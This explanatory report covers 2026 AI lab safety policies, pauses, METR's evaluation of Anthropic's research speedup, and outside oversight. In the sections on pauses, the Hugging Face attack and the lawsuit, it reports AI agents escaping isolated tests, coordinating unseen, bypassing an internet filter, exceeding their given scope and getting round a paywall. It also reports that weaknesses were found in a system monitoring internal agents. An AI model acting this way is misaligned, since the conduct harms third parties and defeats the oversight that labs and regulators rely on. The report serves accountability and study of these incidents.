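Karnofsky believes the old policy led to stronger filters against tricking Claude into helping with weapons, because it got departments with different priorities to cooperate on them. So a promise to stop can improve safety even if the company never stops. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals will motivate staff better than impossible ones.

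### The critics' answer

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic faces competition, but they complain that it had said competition wouldn't change its behaviour. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he should hold it accountable. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, though he guessed there was some truth in the charge.

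He also argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. That fits the policy from October 2024 onwards but overstates what the first version allowed. Williams and Freund point out that the original exception covered only an extreme emergency. Karnofsky seems to have been consistent. His writing from the time discussed escape clauses, and the commenter who felt misled by other employees said Karnofsky's statements to him had been clear and reasonable.

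The critics also object that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes, and this objection is hard to answer. Under the 2023 policy, any change needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, but nobody outside the company could veto it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a reaction from Yudkowsky, who said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader asked where he had said so in advance.

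Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, partly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. After studying it more closely, they took a more favourable view, particularly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports were valuable and helped make up for what Anthropic had dropped. The lost promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that the company would pause. They thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and then invoke the exception. They also argued that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Amodei's essays that autumn partly addressed that criticism.

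Anthropic changed its promise to pause, and people still dispute whether that broke the promise. No model is publicly known to have crossed a threshold without the safeguards the policy required, so the company is not known to have refused a pause that was due. But it removed the promise when, by Karnofsky's account, keeping it was about to become very burdensome. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this even if everyone acts in good faith.

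### What the labs stopped in 2026

In February Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Over the next seven months OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work. Several of the halts involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Rule or incident? |
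|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Incident |
| OpenAI, August | It couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | Less than four weeks before release began | Written rule |
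| Anthropic, August | Claude models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date given | Incident |
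| OpenAI, September | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within the scope it was given | The public release planned for October | No new date given | Its own tests |

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest case of a lab applying a written rule about stopping. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported the company's warning that the model might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The company seems to have followed its framework, which requires a halt only until it has specified safeguards. But the release began just 27 days after the reported warning, and OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

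As far as outsiders can see, the other August pauses also set the companies back only a little. OpenAI described its pause in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, after the training had restarted. Anthropic described its pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day. Each company lost some weeks of work on particular kinds of training, but neither is known to have missed a launch as a result.

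OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases of agents probing American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had more safeguards. It has not said publicly what the pause cost. Gray Swan has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI evidently restarted at least some of the work.

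OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, is the closest example of a lab stopping because of its own test results. No outsider is known to have forced the decision, and the model had not yet caused a public disaster. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another attack would have been ruinous for a company already facing investigations over the last one.

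These pauses make Karnofsky's prediction look a little too pessimistic about what a lab will do alone. He was right that the written policies wouldn't be the main cause of a pause. Most of the pauses followed embarrassing failures, when continuing was risky for the company.

### "Pacing the frontier"

In July 2026, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for tools to slow down AI development. A lab today can reliably stop only itself, and such tools would let developers slow down together.

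Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that he had proposed three steps. Labs would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access to their models, data and staff. The industry would coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments would cooperate globally.

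Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. But the steps that would slow a lab down depend on other people. Mowshowitz found the same division in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic has since added one small delay of its own, the 14-day wait for new models, but it is leaving the longer wait to Congress.

Amodei sounded less conditional on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. WPXI reports that he promised Anthropic would spend "as long as is necessary" on training and releasing its models to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. Taken literally, this promise restores much of what version 3 removed, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But he named no test, threshold or judge, and Anthropic's written policy still contains no such promise. Anthropic has already rewritten that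 policy, and a promise made in a speech is easier to forget than a published one.

In an interview the same day, Amodei compared AI's progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He said Anthropic's idea of pacing was to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the extra speed to build the model in the right way. This is only an analogy, but going from 60 to 90 is still a 50% increase, so "pacing" here means accelerating less than the company could rather than stopping.

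According to TheWrap, Altman had said the day before that it was time for "more caution, not less caution", and that it would be very bad if companies treated the next four years like the last four. He asked for shared safety standards but didn't offer to slow down alone. OpenAI has still made some sacrifices. Brockman said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. The company also cited safety concerns when it ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, the year Anthropic raised a record sum from its own listing.

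### Has any lab given up a lead?

Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, keeping it for research, which let OpenAI start the chatbot boom. Anthropic was then a small, privately held company with no product to protect. No lab is known to have made a comparable choice since the industry became so valuable.

The closest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved when it was already behind on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points in late September, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a chance to regain the lead, though it wasn't giving up a lead it already held.

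A harder case, Karnofsky's grey zone, would be a model that works well, sells well and has caused no incident, but whose makers can't show that it is safe. Customers would be waiting, and some of the staff would sincerely believe the tests were too strict. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to stop in that situation, but its current policy leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

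## Can outsiders check what a lab says about its safety?

A company that decides for itself when to stop also holds most of the evidence about whether that was the right decision. In 2026, outsiders were able to examine two companies unusually closely, Anthropic at its own invitation and OpenAI after its agents had attacked another company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a safety team expects.

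Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to its study of Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, including scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

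METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any speedup) to 2.9. Including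 other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that rival developers might tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, but thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run, or find that the idea was no good.

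The depth of METR's access affected its conclusions. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it saw more detailed data, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of part of the assessment. An evaluator with less time might have stopped at one of the earlier views.

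METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. This happened partway through the process, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders had lacked the same information about OpenAI when it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety. METR also reported that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

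### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speedup in the coming weeks.

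Some history supports McCandlish. He helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed every lab that larger models would be better. But a company that cared nothing about safety would also want to hide its best methods, and Anthropic alone decided what to cut. Someone independent of both organisations could judge whether each redaction was necessary if they had access to the full text.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should work like scientists and publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views, not just their conclusions. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so evaluators have no agreed standard to audit against. If they published their evidence, labs could learn each other's safety methods,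 and outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, could help set the standards. Readers could also tell strict evaluators from lenient ones more easily.

METR acknowledged that its assessment of Anthropic didn't meet this standard. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, even though its own staff disagreed about how to interpret it. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Labs may be more willing to reveal how their models could misbehave than how they improve them. That would be a problem for anyone trying to check how fast AI is improving, because the evidence would also reveal how labs improve it.

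### A risk report that understated the speedup

METR's access did let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

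The public statement was therefore accurate as a best guess but didn't convey how close the guess was to two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic had disclosed some of its uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) noted in August that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements.

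The factor of two matters because Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further. She read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

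METR's own guesses put AI close to the threshold of doubling the pace of progress by itself. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). The total speedup would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace (1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2), which is well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. This rough calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. Anthropic wouldn't be obliged to pause even if the threshold were crossed.

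METR had criticised Anthropic before, in a May review of the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe (METR, 2026). The review found that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore correct a lab's reasoning as well as its conclusions, at least when the lab cooperates.

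### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated, but they got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. One of the two models involved was unreleased.

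OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stricter controls and better-isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI also paused some training. The company was fairly open about the incident once it knew what had happened, but the victim noticed the break-in first.

METR published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers. Cotra says METR left out its prompts and code, but a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The public therefore got a better view of the evidence from this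 investigation than from METR's longer assessment of Anthropic.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

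### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by testing dangerous models without adequate security and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

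These claims are unproven. The figure of 80 also means little until the state shows what it counts as an incident, since an agent that briefly opens a forbidden website is a much smaller problem than one that breaks into a company. Bonta's office, which served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, says nobody knows the full extent of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

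OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI is right that other labs have had similar problems. Claude models broke into three organisations during faulty tests, and Anthropic has since said that Claude also got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal project, without anyone asking it to. But problems with other labs' models don't rebut the charge that OpenAI overlooked warning signs about its own.

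The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A lab can't easily claim to be surprised by the danger it was founded to prevent. If the argument succeeds, it may make labs more careful, but it may also make their lawyers wary of publishing warnings.

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that an invited evaluator can't. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives answer questions under oath, which is how Brockman's private journal became public in Musk's case. But the evidence usually comes out long after the events it concerns, and the case may settle before anyone learns what the state could have proved.

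### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders now have several ways to check a lab, and they differ most in who can keep the checker out.

| Means of checking | Who chooses the checker? | What can it see? | What can it publish? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exclusions | Its findings, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly | Bad publicity, and whatever Anthropic decides to change |
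| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | What each agreed project requires | Varies by assessor | Bad publicity or private advice, and whatever OpenAI decides to change |
| Employees who speak out | The employees themselves | What their jobs show them | Little, unless they risk their jobs or a lawsuit | Officials may investigate |
| California's lawsuit | The state's elected attorney general | What a court orders OpenAI to produce | What comes out in filings or at a trial | A court can impose penalties or order changes |
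| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission, which can appoint experts | The model, including its source code if necessary | Limited by duties of confidentiality | Fines, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| The White House Accord | Each company | Varies by company | Varies by company | No legal penalty |

Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than any other lab has. Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators in the company, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. This work is separate from the assessment of the company's speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the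 design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but see less than METR does. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

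According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares this access to banking supervision. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR and Anthropic also have close professional ties, since Karnofsky worked with METR on safety policies before he joined Anthropic.

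METR's published criticisms are decent evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from finding fault. METR said that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that its August report understated the speedup. It made the second criticism two weeks before the company's record share sale. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end the arrangement, and METR has acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticises redactions. Karpf made a similar objection to the comparison with banks.

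OpenAI has been more cautious, even though Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the day California sued, it signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz goes through the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.
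- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and worthwhile projects, but that the projects fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could therefore do excellent work on an agreed question and never come across the incident the public most needs to know about.

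### Employees who speak out

Employees see things that nobody thought to include in an evaluator's contract. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and all three have criticised the terms OpenAI gave its new assessors. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" when assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

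OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them, since a company has to protect some secrets even from people it trusts, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Either way, the firings could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, much as OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged former staff from speaking out.

Whistleblower law would only partly help outsiders check a lab's safety claims. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't clearly protect employees who tell an outside evaluator or a journalist, and it may not protect an engineer from another department who notices the danger.

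The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. An incident without physical harm counts in only a few circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. So even a serious break-in might not qualify. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information about OpenAI to come forward, so employees may still influence the case.

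### Compulsory audits and the White House Accord

If audits were compulsory, a lab could not turn evaluators away. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this, because the European Commission can demand access to a powerful model and appoint independent experts to examine it. In the United States, June's draft bill and Amodei's proposed law would make audits compulsory.

Making audits compulsory wouldn't settle who pays the auditors or what they should look for. A lab that could pick its own auditor would have a reason to pick a lenient one. A government agency could assign auditors instead, but it would probably have to choose from the same small group of experts, many of whom know people at the labs. The auditors would also still need the agreed standard that Cotra says is missing.

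For now, outside checks on American labs rest mainly on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" AI development. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest safety survey, so the pledge could make a real difference there if the company keeps it.

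OpenAI says its four projects fulfil its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. Anthropic's much deeper arrangement with METR would count towards the same pledge. A lab can therefore satisfy the Accord without letting anyone see enough to contradict its safety claims. If an auditor does find a problem, nobody has the legal power under the Accord to make the lab fix it.
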